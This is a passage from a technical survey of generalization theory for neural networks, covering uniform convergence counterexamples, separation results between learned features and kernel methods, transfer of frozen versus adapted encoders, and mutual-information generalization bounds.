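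For trained encoders, the weakness of earlier valid bounds has been traced to a constant at least as large as the number of possible inputs. A sample large enough to make such a bound useful would contain even the rarest input many times, so there would be no unseen inputs to generalize to.

### What the memorising encoder proves

The example refutes the claim that the formula holds for every encoder that training might return, but it doesn't show that gradient descent returns encoders like this one. The same is true of Bansal and colleagues' altered encoder, which did not come from training.

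Zhang and colleagues' network memorised random labels despite the noise in stochastic gradient descent. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues knew that a trained encoder can overfit but argued that this noise prevents it, which can't be true in general. A valid formula needs a quantity that distinguishes training on random labels from training on the true ones, and I(X;Z) alone can't be relied on to do so. Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound for trained encoders includes an additional term to measure this overfitting.

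There is also evidence that solutions that generalize poorly can be rare among the networks that fit a sample. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that networks sampled at random from those that fit the training data generalize if the labels are noise-free and follow a rule the networks can represent. Harel and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy labels, but only for networks with binary weights. Under these conditions, a network can generalize even if training does nothing to avoid solutions that memorise the data.

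### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

An obvious repair is to prove uniform convergence only for the networks that gradient descent finds. Many bounds published after Zhang and colleagues' experiment were derived this way, usually by limiting the norms of the weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) noticed that some of these bounds got worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after each image. With ten times as many images, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while two prominent bounds grew by a factor of almost five. The norms in the bounds had grown faster than the square root of the number of training images. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

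They then asked how small a uniform convergence bound could possibly be. For a given training procedure, first discard an unlucky fraction δ of all possible samples. Keep only the classifiers that the procedure returns on the remaining samples, and compute

$$\sup_{S,\,S'}\left|R(f_S)-\hat R_{S'}(f_S)\right|.$$

S and S′ range over the remaining samples, f_S is the classifier trained on S, and the last term is its error on S′. The tightest bound is the smallest value of this expression over all choices of samples to discard. It is two-sided because the absolute value counts differences in both directions. It also includes each classifier's error on samples other than the one it was trained on, which causes problems for the bound.

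Their simplest example is a linear classifier. This version has n = 10,000 training examples, each with 10,000,001 coordinates. The first coordinate is 0.02 when the label y is +1 and −0.02 when y is −1, so it determines the label. The other ten million contain Gaussian noise, scaled so that the noise vector has a squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and training adds yx to them for each example x. After training, the first weight is 200, and the other weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

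The table shows the score for the correct class. A negative total is an error.

| Input | From the first coordinate | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise in a training example adds 32 to its margin because the weights include that example's noise vector. A new example's noise vector is nearly orthogonal to all the training ones, so it adds little to the margin. The classifier classifies every training example correctly and misclassifies about 0.004% of new ones. But it misclassifies every example in S′, the training sample with all the noise vectors negated.

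Such samples can't all be discarded as unlucky, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and S′ is exactly as likely as S. If the discarded samples have a total probability of at most δ, then S and S′ both remain with probability at least 1 − 2δ, which is at least one half for δ up to 1/4. For a typical pair, the classifier trained on S has a true error close to 0 but an error of 100% on S′. The tightest bound is therefore nearly 100%, even though it covers only classifiers that training returns, and almost all of those have a true error close to 0.

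The standard norm bound for linear heads does no better. The weight vector has length 6√n, so √n cancels out of the capacity term 2BR/(γ√n). With γ = 30, nearly every training example has a margin of at least γ, and the capacity term is 226 percentage points for any n, as long as the number of noise coordinates grows with n.

This example has no trained encoder. The features are the inputs themselves, so they don't depend on how training uses the labels. Uniform convergence also fails for another of Nagarajan and Kolter's constructions, an infinitely wide network with a frozen hidden layer. An independent encoder is therefore not enough for a useful uniform convergence bound. The number of features also has to be modest compared with n, as it was for the head with 512 features and 50,000 examples.

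### The same failure in a trained network

Nagarajan and Kolter also built an example without special noise coordinates. They drew 1,000-dimensional inputs from two concentric spheres, one per class, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on n examples, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

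The bad sample consists of each training point moved straight across to the other sphere and given that sphere's label. Since both classes are uniformly distributed over their spheres, this sample is again as likely as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in it, even when the sample contained around 60,000 points. Plots of the network's decision boundary show that, between the spheres, it bends away from each training point far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. New points almost never land in these small misclassified regions.

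This part of the argument relies on an experiment, because nobody has derived the trained weights in closed form. The experiment is still closer to practice than the memorising encoder, since ordinary training produced the network. The network generalizes well, but the proof method fails. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training data. They tested this only in settings they designed.

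### One-sided bounds and regularization

The counterexample relies on the classifier doing worse on the negated sample than on new data. A generalization guarantee only has to rule out a classifier that does worse on new data than in training, so the argument may not rule out a one-sided bound, which limits R − R̂ without the absolute value. In the linear example, it does not, because almost all the classifiers have a true error R close to zero, and R − R̂ can never exceed R.

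Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this. They object that existing techniques bound both sides and are hard to make purely one-sided. Even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in their examples. The one-sided argument for the linear example uses the true errors, which a bound is supposed to control.

The counterexamples also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector. Weight decay would make no difference in the linear example. With the training objective used there, it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged, including the wrong ones on the negated sample. To help, a penalty would have to shrink the noise weights relative to the informative one.

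### Bounds on a nearby classifier

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but propose to apply uniform convergence to a different classifier. They compare the trained classifier f with a surrogate f̃ and split the expected gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb E[R(f)-\hat R(f)] = \mathbb E[R(f)-R(\tilde f)] + \mathbb E[R(\tilde f)-\hat R(\tilde f)] + \mathbb E[\hat R(\tilde f)-\hat R(f)].$$

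Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. The surrogate may make more training errors than f, as long as it depends less on the details of the sample.

A poor choice of surrogate makes the equation circular. In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a classifier that is right on every input. The last two terms are then zero, but the first is R(f) itself, the quantity in question. Negrea and colleagues avoid this by deleting some information about the sample and averaging over the classifiers that training could have returned given the remaining information. On average, this surrogate has the same true error as f, so the first term is zero.

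They demonstrate this on a simplified version of Nagarajan and Kolter's argument. The inputs are strings of, say, 100 random bits, and the label records whether at most half of them are ones. The classifier is wrong only on strings that differ from a training input in every bit and are not themselves in the training sample. With 10,000 training examples, the chance that it misclassifies a new random string is below 10⁻²⁶. Yet it is wrong on the whole sample of opposites, made by flipping every bit of each training input, so any uniform convergence bound for the original classifiers is close to 100%.

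The surrogate discards the first 30 bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. It then misclassifies a given opposite only if the redrawn bits match the original ones, which has a probability of about one in a billion. That is low enough for uniform convergence to work, and the theorem limits the original classifier's expected gap to about 0.013 percentage points.

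Their other example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the fitted function passes through every noisy label. Bartlett and colleagues had shown that, for some distributions of the features, its error on new data still approaches the noise variance σ², the lowest possible value. Uniform convergence fails for the fitted functions but works for a surrogate fitted to the same inputs with noise-free labels. The surrogate's error on the noisy training labels is about σ², which accounts for the part of the gap between training error and error on new data that uniform convergence cannot explain. Negrea and colleagues originally claimed a result under weaker conditions, but adopted those of Bartlett and colleagues after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. The corrected bound essentially matches the earlier one.

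This is a good defence of uniform convergence as one step in a proof. But the surrogates require knowing how to redraw part of an input or what the labels would be without noise, and in practice we don't know either. Negrea and colleagues don't construct a surrogate for a real image classifier.

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that two-sided bounds on the trained classifiers themselves can be nearly vacuous even when the classifiers generalize well. Later papers sometimes cite the counterexample without these qualifications. For example, *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) cites it as an argument that uniform convergence is insufficient for deep learning, which is a broader claim.

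### Bounds that cannot be tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction to uniform convergence and considers any formula that computes an upper limit on a classifier's error from the classifier and its training sample. The formula is *uniformly tight* if this limit is close to the true error with high probability for every training algorithm and data distribution.

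Their definition of *overparameterized* starts with a set of classifiers and a collection of data distributions, each of which some classifier in the set fits perfectly. The setting is overparameterized, regardless of the number of parameters, if no algorithm can reliably reach a low error from n examples on a distribution picked at random from the collection. This means that many classifiers fit the sample, and the sample isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

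Suppose there are 20,000 images, all equally likely, and a network that can represent every way of dividing them into two classes. Someone chooses the true labels by coin flips and draws a training sample of 10,000. Now compare two algorithms.

1. The first has a favourite labelling, which it returns whenever the labelling fits the sample. By luck, the favourite is the true labelling, so the error is 0.
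2. The second returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample. It is wrong on about half of the images outside the sample. Those make up at least half of all images, so its error is about 25% or more.

In both cases, the returned classifier is a random labelling that agrees with the sample. A formula that uses only the classifier and the sample cannot distinguish the cases. An error estimate of 12.5% is off by at least about 12.5 points in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. A valid upper bound has to allow for the second case, so it is at least 25 points too high in the first. Gastpar and colleagues prove that this happens for a large share of algorithm-distribution combinations whenever the sample size is at most half the VC dimension.

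Knowing the algorithm can help in estimating its error. For example, if it always returns the same labelling, one can measure that labelling's error on the sample. Gastpar and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for bounds that may use a full description of the algorithm. If the algorithm learns one group of tasks well, but samples from those tasks look much like samples from other tasks on which it fails, nobody can tell from the sample whether it has succeeded. The better it does on the first group, the less accurately any bound can estimate its error across both groups.

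Gastpar and colleagues give an example with 11 classes. The inputs are lists of numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of these numbers modulo 11, with unknown weights. Any two different weightings disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, so the algorithm's error is either 0 or about 91%. The algorithms in the theorem return a weighting from a restricted set whenever one fits the sample. If there are fewer examples than weights, every formula misses the true error by at least 45 points in more than 40% of cases, averaged over the tasks. Guessing 0 or 91% at random would be wrong in half of cases. Gastpar and colleagues point out that neural networks can represent the two-class version, and that gradient descent provably learns some of these functions with certain architectures.

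Gastpar and colleagues' theorems cover many more kinds of bounds than Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, but the requirement they prove bounds can't meet is stricter. They show that a bound must be loose somewhere, possibly on data that no one cares about, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter show a failure on a single, easy distribution. Gastpar and colleagues' theorems therefore don't rule out a tight bound for a particular network on real photographs. They also don't apply to a linear head on 512 frozen features with 50,000 examples, because that is enough data to learn the head whatever the distribution, or to error estimates from held-out data.

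Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to get uniformly tight bounds in overparameterized settings. One is to state which data distributions the bound is meant to be tight for, which would exclude cases such as coin-flip labels. The other is to make assumptions about the algorithm that prevent it from learning any group of tasks of the kind used in the second theorem, but this limits what the algorithm can learn. They acknowledge that other researchers may not consider uniform tightness important, because it is easy to check whether a bound is tight for a network that has already been trained.

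In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) also favours assumptions about the data, and suggests that a bound could incorporate them through unlabelled examples. He presents a method that uses such examples to estimate a network's generalization without measuring its complexity, and reports that the estimates are remarkably precise.

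## Proofs that learned features can need fewer examples than fixed ones

Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating which data distributions a bound is meant for. Once a theorem fixes the distribution, it can also compare two ways of learning. A separation theorem describes a task that one method can learn from few examples, while every method in some other class needs many. So even a correct analysis of fixed features can be wrong about a trained network, which may need far less data for the same task.

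### Targets with a few hidden directions

In the standard case, an input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the value to be predicted depends on only r directions:

$$f^*(x) = g(u_1\cdot x,\ \dots,\ u_r\cdot x).$$

Here g is a polynomial of degree p. The target is called *single-index* if r = 1 and *multi-index* if r is larger. The learner receives noisy values of f\* but not the directions. If it had the directions, it could discard the rest of the input and solve a much smaller problem in r dimensions.

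A useful example comes from Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*. It has one hidden direction u and degree 4. With z = u·x, the target is

$$f^*(x) = \frac{z^2-1}{2} + \frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{4\sqrt3}.$$

The target has variance 1, and its two uncorrelated terms each contribute half of it. A learner that finds only the quadratic term therefore has a squared error of 0.5.

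### What fixed features need

A kernel method fits a linear head on fixed features, of which there may be infinitely many. If the features favour no direction of the input space, the fitted function always has the form

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,h(x\cdot x_i)$$

for some fixed function h. This covers ridge regression on infinitely many random features, and also very wide fully connected networks of any depth in the lazy regime. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, prove that with clearly fewer than d^(ℓ+1) examples, no such method can fit more than the part of the target that has degree ℓ or less. A target of degree p therefore takes about d^p examples, even if it depends on a single direction.

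Ghorbani and colleagues' inputs are uniform on a sphere. For d = 100, the degree-4 polynomials on the sphere with no lower-degree part form a space of about 4.4 million dimensions. The n functions h(x·xᵢ) cover at most n of those dimensions, and by symmetry the subspace they cover is equally likely to have any orientation. On average, it therefore contains at most a fraction n/4,400,000 of the variance of any given target in this space, or 0.23% with 10,000 examples. This limit holds even if the labels are noise-free and the coefficients aᵢ are chosen with knowledge of the target.

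For the example target, a kernel method with 10,000 examples can therefore learn the quadratic term at best, and its error stays near 0.5. (Gaussian inputs with 100 coordinates almost all have a length close to 10, so the sphere is a good stand-in for them.)

*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that a linear head on random features can approximate a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), to within a squared error of 1/50 only if the number of features or the size of the head's weights grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Otherwise no good head exists, so more examples don't help. Gradient descent, by contrast, is known to learn single neurons, at least without the bias b.

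This theorem requires extreme accuracy, however. The neuron's weight vector has length d³, so for d = 100, w·x has a standard deviation of a million, yet the typical error must be 0.14. Ghorbani and colleagues' result is closer to practice because the neuron's weight vector has length 1. They show that if the number of random features grows only as a fixed power of d, some error remains no matter how many examples there are.

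### What a trained network needs

Damian and colleagues prove an upper bound for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor κ for how unevenly the target curves along its hidden directions, the number of examples it needs is

$$n \approx d^2 r + d\,r^p.$$

For d = 100, r = 1 and p = 4, this is 10,100, while d^p is 100 million. With three hidden directions (r = 3), it is 38,100. The exponent p now applies to r instead of d.

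The theorem's two main conditions are that the inputs are Gaussian and that the matrix of second derivatives of f\*, averaged over inputs, has rank r. The second condition means that the target's curvature must not average to zero along any hidden direction. In the example, the quadratic term has a constant curvature of 1 along u and the quartic term's curvature averages to zero, so the condition holds and κ is 1.

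The two sample sizes are best read as statements about scaling. Counting dimensions as above suggests that a kernel method needs several million examples rather than 100 million, which still leaves a factor of several hundred. The upper bound is also weak at high accuracy. It limits the average absolute error, beyond what label noise causes, to a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,r^p}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{r^p}{m}} + \frac{1}{n^{1/4}}.$$

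The last term is 0.1 at 10,000 examples and doesn't reach 0.01 until 100 million.

Damian and colleagues ran experiments on the same target with only ten input dimensions. Their trained network reached almost zero excess error even with 100 hidden neurons. Random features and the linearised network levelled off at 0.5, having fitted only the quadratic term.

### How one gradient step finds the direction

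The proof follows a simple training procedure.

1. Subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels.
2. Start with random hidden weights wⱼ and head weights aⱼ of +1 or −1, arranged in pairs so that the network's output is zero everywhere.
3. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights. Weight decay is set so that this step also erases their initial values, leaving only the gradient.
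4. Draw new random biases, freeze the hidden layer, and fit the head by ridge regression.

Because the output is zero at the start, the error on each example is just the negative of its label. If H denotes the average matrix of second derivatives, the hidden weights after the step are proportional to

$$2a_j\,\mathbb E\big[f^*(x)\,x\,\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x\ge0\}\big] \approx \frac{2a_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,Hw_j.$$

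In the example, H = uuᵀ, so Hwⱼ = (u·wⱼ)u. Each neuron now points along u or its opposite, whatever direction it started with. With several hidden directions, the new weights lie in the space these directions span, and the rank condition ensures they cover all of it.

This also explains the d² in the sample size. A random unit vector in d dimensions overlaps with u by about 1/√d, so the useful part of the gradient has about that length. Averaging over n examples leaves noise of about 1/√n in each of the d coordinates, for a total length of √(d/n). The useful part exceeds the noise only when 1/√d is larger than √(d/n), which requires n to exceed d². For d = 100 and n = 10,000, both lengths are about 0.1, ignoring constants.

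After the step, every feature is a function of the single number u·x, with a kink at a point set by the neuron's bias. A weighted sum of such features can approximate any smooth curve. Fitting the head is now a one-dimensional problem, and Damian and colleagues complete the proof with a standard capacity bound.

The second term of the sample size is d·r^p when the encoder and the head are trained on the same examples. With fresh examples for the head, the term falls to r^p. For d = 100, r = 10 and p = 4, this reduces the total from 1.1 million examples to 110,000. Damian and colleagues suspect that the extra factor d comes from their method of proof and that a more careful analysis could remove it.

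The theorem covers an encoder that depends on the labels, but not ordinary joint training. The encoder is updated once and then frozen, and steps 1, 3 and 4 all depart from common practice. Damian and colleagues leave training both layers together to future work because the dependence between the layers is hard to control.

### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

For quadratic targets there is no proved advantage at all. A kernel method needs about d² examples and so does the trained network.

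The advantage also shrinks if the target's average curvature is zero, as it is when the quadratic term is removed from the example. The first gradient step then has no useful part of size 1/√d, and only much smaller terms carry information about u. For such single-index targets, Damian and colleagues derive a lower bound of about d^(p/2) examples for gradient training. The table compares the sample sizes for d = 100 and one hidden direction, again without constants and logarithms.

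| Degree p | Kernel method | Trained network, average curvature not zero | Lower limit for gradient training, average curvature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | cannot occur |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 6 | 10¹² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |

At degree 4 the lower limit is no higher than the d² of the favourable case, so the argument shows a need for more examples only from degree 5 upwards. The argument is also partly heuristic, because the underlying theorem lets an adversary choose the errors, and Damian and colleagues replace these with random sampling noise of size 1/√n. The theorem covers algorithms that use the labels only through averages of the label times some function of the input, and the errors are errors in those averages. It does not cover gradient descent that reuses examples, because after the first step the network's outputs depend on those examples' labels.

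Other methods can need fewer examples than gradient descent. Damian and colleagues cite an algorithm by Chen and Meka that needs a number of examples proportional to d, although multiplied by a factor that probably grows exponentially in r. The algorithm isn't a form of gradient descent and depends on a specially designed starting point.

Fixed features also have guarantees. Yehudai and Shamir prove that stochastic gradient descent on a wide network can compete with any polynomial of bounded degree and bounded coefficients. Their proof shows that the network performs about as well as, or better than, a head on its initial random features. The result holds for any distribution of inputs with length at most 1, so it doesn't need Gaussian data. But it requires an impractical width. For quadratic polynomials in 100 dimensions, the formula gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ neurons.

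The kernel lower bound also requires features that favour no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a cubic target that is a sum of one-coordinate terms. A linear head on frozen hidden weights that point along the coordinate axes achieved a much lower error than the trivial predictor, while the linearised network with random weights did no better than the trivial predictor. Choosing the axis-aligned weights required knowing the target. Pretraining on other data may similarly align an encoder's features with the target, in which case the lower bound doesn't apply.

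### Frozen features from related tasks

Another theorem by Damian and colleagues concerns a network that takes its gradient step on about d²r examples of one target and is then frozen. Fitting a head to a new target that depends on the same hidden directions takes only about r^p examples, however large d is. Up to constants and logarithms, no method can do better in general, even if it knows the directions. They tested this with a purely cubic target. After pretraining on at least d² examples of a related target, the network's error on the cubic target fell quickly with only a few examples. After pretraining on d examples or fewer, it needed about d³ examples of the cubic target.

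The theorem assumes that both targets use exactly the same directions. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, study tasks that share an encoder only approximately. They compare two ways of pretraining on many source tasks. The first, which is the method in Tripuraneni and colleagues' theorem, fits a single encoder to all the tasks. The second learns an encoder that needs only a small change to work well for each task. They construct a family of tasks on which the first method fails completely.

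In a version with d = 100, two of the input coordinates have variance 1 and the other 98 have variance 0.02. Every task is a linear function of the input, with weights

$$\theta = 5Bw + \delta.$$

The matrix B contains two directions among the 98 low-variance coordinates. All tasks share B, and pretraining should discover it. The vectors w and δ have length 1 and differ from task to task, and δ involves only the two high-variance coordinates. The shared part 5Bw contributes 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 to the label variance, and the deviation δ contributes 1.

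An encoder with two linear features cannot represent both parts. If it must stay the same for all tasks, it minimizes the training loss by keeping the two high-variance coordinates. This is true whatever B is, so the pretrained encoder contains no information about B, even with infinitely many source tasks and unlimited data for each. On a new task with n examples and noise variance σ², the worst-case error is of order σ²d/n, the same as for linear regression on the new task alone. This lower bound also applies to methods that fine-tune the encoder on the new task, because the information about B is lost before fine-tuning starts.

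Pretraining that allows for later changes does find B. The error on the new task is then on the order of the smaller of σ/√n and σ²d/n. With σ = 1 and n = 400, this is 0.05, ignoring constants, compared with 0.25 for the other encoder. With 10,000 examples both errors are 0.01, so the benefit is limited to moderate sample sizes. In simulations by Chua and colleagues with 1,000 source tasks, the encoder trained to stay fixed learned the wrong directions, as predicted, and did much worse on the hardest new tasks.

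The theorem assumes the worst case for B and the new task, and it gives the encoder only as many features as there are shared directions. An encoder with four features instead of two could keep both B and the high-variance coordinates. With unlimited source data it would learn all four, and the head would have only four weights to fit. The error would be about 4σ²/n, or 0.01 at n = 400, which is lower than for either method in the theorem. Chua and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU networks, but it embeds the same linear tasks in a network and has the same limitation.

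All of this is consistent with Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound for frozen encoders, which assumes that one encoder fits all the tasks exactly. Chua and colleagues show that a lot can depend on that assumption.

### An error that more target data cannot remove

Huang and Huang (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching*, compare frozen and adapted encoders for generative models. In flow matching, a network learns velocities that carry random noise to samples from the desired distribution. Training is a regression on these velocities, so the error splits as it does in ordinary regression:

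$$\text{error} = \|F - m_\varphi\|^2 + D(\varphi).$$

F is the fitted velocity and m_φ is the best possible prediction from the features φ. D(φ) is the error of that best prediction, so it doesn't depend on the head or on the number of target examples. For example, in a plain regression with the target x₁ + 0.3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, an encoder that returns only x₁ has D = 0.09.

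The adapted method trains the encoder and head together on the target data, with a penalty on how far the features move from their pretrained values. Its error bound replaces D(φ) with the error from learning a correction to the encoder, plus a bias that depends on the strength of the penalty. This is an improvement if the correction is smooth and involves few input coordinates.

Huang and Huang also prove a lower bound on the error of every generator that receives the shared inputs only through the frozen features. This is needed because the upper bound for the frozen encoder might be loose, so comparing two upper bounds would not prove that adaptation is better. If the lost information outweighs the other sources of error and the penalty vanishes as the data grow, the adapted method's error shrinks at a strictly faster rate than the frozen method's. The proofs concern networks that nearly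 minimise the training objective, and Huang and Huang do not claim that gradient descent finds them.

Adaptation can also do harm when the source data are a poor match for the target data. One remedy is to hold out some target data and use it to choose among the candidates, including one trained on target data alone. With high probability, the chosen candidate does no worse than that one.

### Which new classes benefit

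The results so far concern predicting numbers or generating samples. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) study classifiers in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*. They analyse a two-layer network after one gradient step, in the limit where the numbers of examples, inputs and neurons grow in proportion. They find that the features consist mainly of a random part left over from the initial weights and a learned part. With two training classes, the learned part depends on a new input x only through β·x, where β is proportional to the difference between the class means.

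Damian and colleagues remove this kind of linear signal from the labels before training, and their network learns from the curvature instead. Finding a linear signal takes about d examples rather than d², which is why one step is enough here with far less data.

The formula shows which unseen classes the features will separate. If the means of two new classes both overlap strongly with β but with opposite signs, the features push the classes apart. If the overlaps have the same sign, the learned part pulls the classes together, although each class by itself forms a tighter cluster. If two inputs differ only in directions orthogonal to β, the learned part is the same for both, so only the random part distinguishes them. Training on K classes gives one direction β for each pair of classes, or K(K−1)/2 in total. More classes can therefore help, but only if the new inputs overlap with the added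 directions.

Yoo and colleagues obtained the statements about clustering by evaluating their formulas numerically for Gaussian classes, and they say that a rigorous account needs more work. Their experiments with images of cars, birds and products mostly support these statements. Unseen classes usually clustered better if they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding training classes improved the clustering only if the added classes were related.

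### Other data and deeper networks

Few of these results go beyond Gaussian inputs and two layers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) departs from Gaussian inputs by modeling an image as three patches, two with signals and one with noise. In its hard examples, the signal for a class appears with a random sign. Any linear convolutional network gets half of these examples wrong because the signs cancel, while a two-layer ReLU network with suitable weights makes no errors. But this result concerns what the two networks can represent, not how many examples they need, and a linear head on fixed nonlinear features might also detect the signal.

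Simon and colleagues cite the theorems on single- and multi-index targets as proof that networks can beat kernel methods by learning relevant features. They also cite 2025 results that give exact formulas for the training of two-layer networks with quadratic activations. But each of these models captures only part of nonlinear learning, and no common framework has emerged. A gap proved on Gaussian data is also weak evidence of how much the features of a particular pretrained network need to change. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is often nearly linear in the weights, in which case a theory of fixed features may describe it well.

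## Bounds that count the information an encoder takes from its training data

A guarantee for an encoder trained on the labelled sample has to allow for what the encoder learned about that sample. One way to measure this is mutual information. For two random quantities A and B it is

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B).$$

The entropy H(A) is the average number of bits it takes to describe A, and H(A|B) is the average number for someone who already knows B. A roll of an eight-sided die takes 3 bits to describe. Someone who knows whether the number is even needs only 2, so the parity carries 1 bit about the roll.

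The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much information the features Z = φ(X) contain about a single random input X when the encoder φ is fixed. I(φ;S) instead measures how much information the whole training sample S contains about the encoder, which varies over random draws of S. It is 0 if the encoder was trained on data independent of S. If S is used to choose among a thousand public encoders, it is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

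The simplest bound of this kind doesn't separate the encoder from the head. Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, build on a theorem that Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017. For the error rate, and with information in nats, it reads

$$\left|\mathbb E\left[R(f)-\hat R(f)\right]\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(f;S)}{2n}}.$$

The memorising encoder has a generalization gap of 50 percentage points at n = 10,000, so by this theorem it must contain at least 5,000 nats of information about its training sample.

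### Separate terms for the features and the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues split the network at some layer and treat the two parts differently. Without constants and logarithms, their two theorems are

$$\text{independent encoder:}\quad R-\hat R \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+1}{n}},$$

$$\text{trained encoder:}\quad R-\hat R \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y)+I(\varphi;S)+1}{n}}.$$

I(X;Z|Y) is the information that the features carry about the input beyond its class Y. If there are two equally common classes and the features encode only the correct class, I(X;Z) is 1 bit but I(X;Z|Y) is 0. The information about the class, which the head needs, therefore doesn't increase the bound. The formula that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured had 2^I(X;Z) in the numerator, so the new dependence on I(X;Z|Y) looks like a very large improvement.

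The proof for an independent encoder relies on counting feature values: within a class, Z nearly always takes one of roughly 2^I(X;Z|Y) typical values. The share of the sample with a given value differs a little from that value's true probability, and the generalization gap is the sum of these differences over the values that the head misclassifies.

For a trained encoder, Kawaguchi and colleagues first find a set of about 2^I(φ;S) encoders that contains the trained one with high probability. They apply the first theorem to each encoder in the set and combine the results with a union bound. The union bound adds an I(φ;S) term, just as choosing among M candidates adds ln M.

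The extra term keeps the bound from being small for the memorising encoder. Suppose there are 2^100 equally likely inputs. Anyone who knows the encoder can tell which 10,000 of them were in the sample, which is about 88 bits of information per example. I(X;Z|Y) is practically zero, but the square root in the second theorem is about 7.8, or 780 percentage points.

Pretraining on other data can keep the term small. If fine-tuning changes only 1,000 8-bit weights of an encoder pretrained independently of S, I(φ;S) is at most 8,000 bits. At n = 50,000, this contributes at most 33 points before constants. The actual information may be much lower.

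The theorem also allows a choice of where to split the network. Later layers usually retain less information about the input, but splitting at a later layer puts more trained weights in the encoder, which then holds more information about the training sample. The bound uses the split that gives the smallest value.

### The constants matter

The improvement over the conjectured formula depends on a constant that Kawaguchi and colleagues call G₃. For the error rate it is

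$$G_3=\max_y\sum_{z:\,g(z)\ne y}\sqrt{2C\,\Pr(Z=z\mid Y=y)},$$

where C is the number of classes and the sum covers the typical feature values that the head misclassifies.

Suppose two classes have 2^20 equally likely feature values each, and a head is wrong on 10% of the values. G₃ is then about 205. At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 390 points, whereas the formula without G₃ would give 1.9 points. The smaller figure cannot be right, because the sample contains fewer than 3% of the values, so the head may make no training errors, and the gap would then be 10 points.

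If the values are equally likely, G₃ grows with the square root of their number, which brings back the exponential dependence on the information. Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ stays bounded if the probabilities of the misclassified values, sorted from largest to smallest, decay at least exponentially. A real encoder may or may not satisfy this condition.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, raise this objection and two more. They point out that I(φ;S) may grow with n, so the second bound need not shrink like 1/√n. They also note that the constants include the entropy H(φ|S), which adds to I(φ;S) to give H(φ), the full entropy of the encoder. Random noise in training would normally help by reducing I(φ;S), but here H(φ|S) cancels this reduction. Kawaguchi and colleagues note that one can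 instead fix the random seed, which makes H(φ|S) zero. However, I(φ;S) then equals H(φ).

Both theorems assume finitely many possible inputs and encoders, which is true on a digital computer, but the numbers can be huge. For continuous inputs, a deterministic network with sigmoid activations can have infinite I(X;Z|Y). Kawaguchi and colleagues handle this by sorting the features into bins and adding to the bound twice the largest change in loss that the binning can cause. Smaller bins reduce the added term but increase the information. This works for losses that change gradually. The error rate is harder to handle, because moving a feature vector slightly can change a prediction from right to wrong.

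### Describing the features of two samples

Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid I(φ;S) by comparing the features of training inputs with those of new inputs. Their proof uses a second sample of n examples not used in training.

1. Pass the inputs of both samples through the trained encoder, which gives 2n feature vectors.
2. Choose a probability distribution Q for these vectors, called the prior. It may depend on the encoder, the inputs and the labels.
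3. Require Q to be symmetric: exchanging the features of any two examples with the same label must leave the probability unchanged.
4. Compute the description length, MDL. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution of the features to Q, or the number of extra nats needed to describe the features with a code designed for Q.

For C classes, the gap averaged over training samples then satisfies

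$$\mathbb E\left[R(f)-\hat R(f)\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{MDL}+C+2}{n}}.$$

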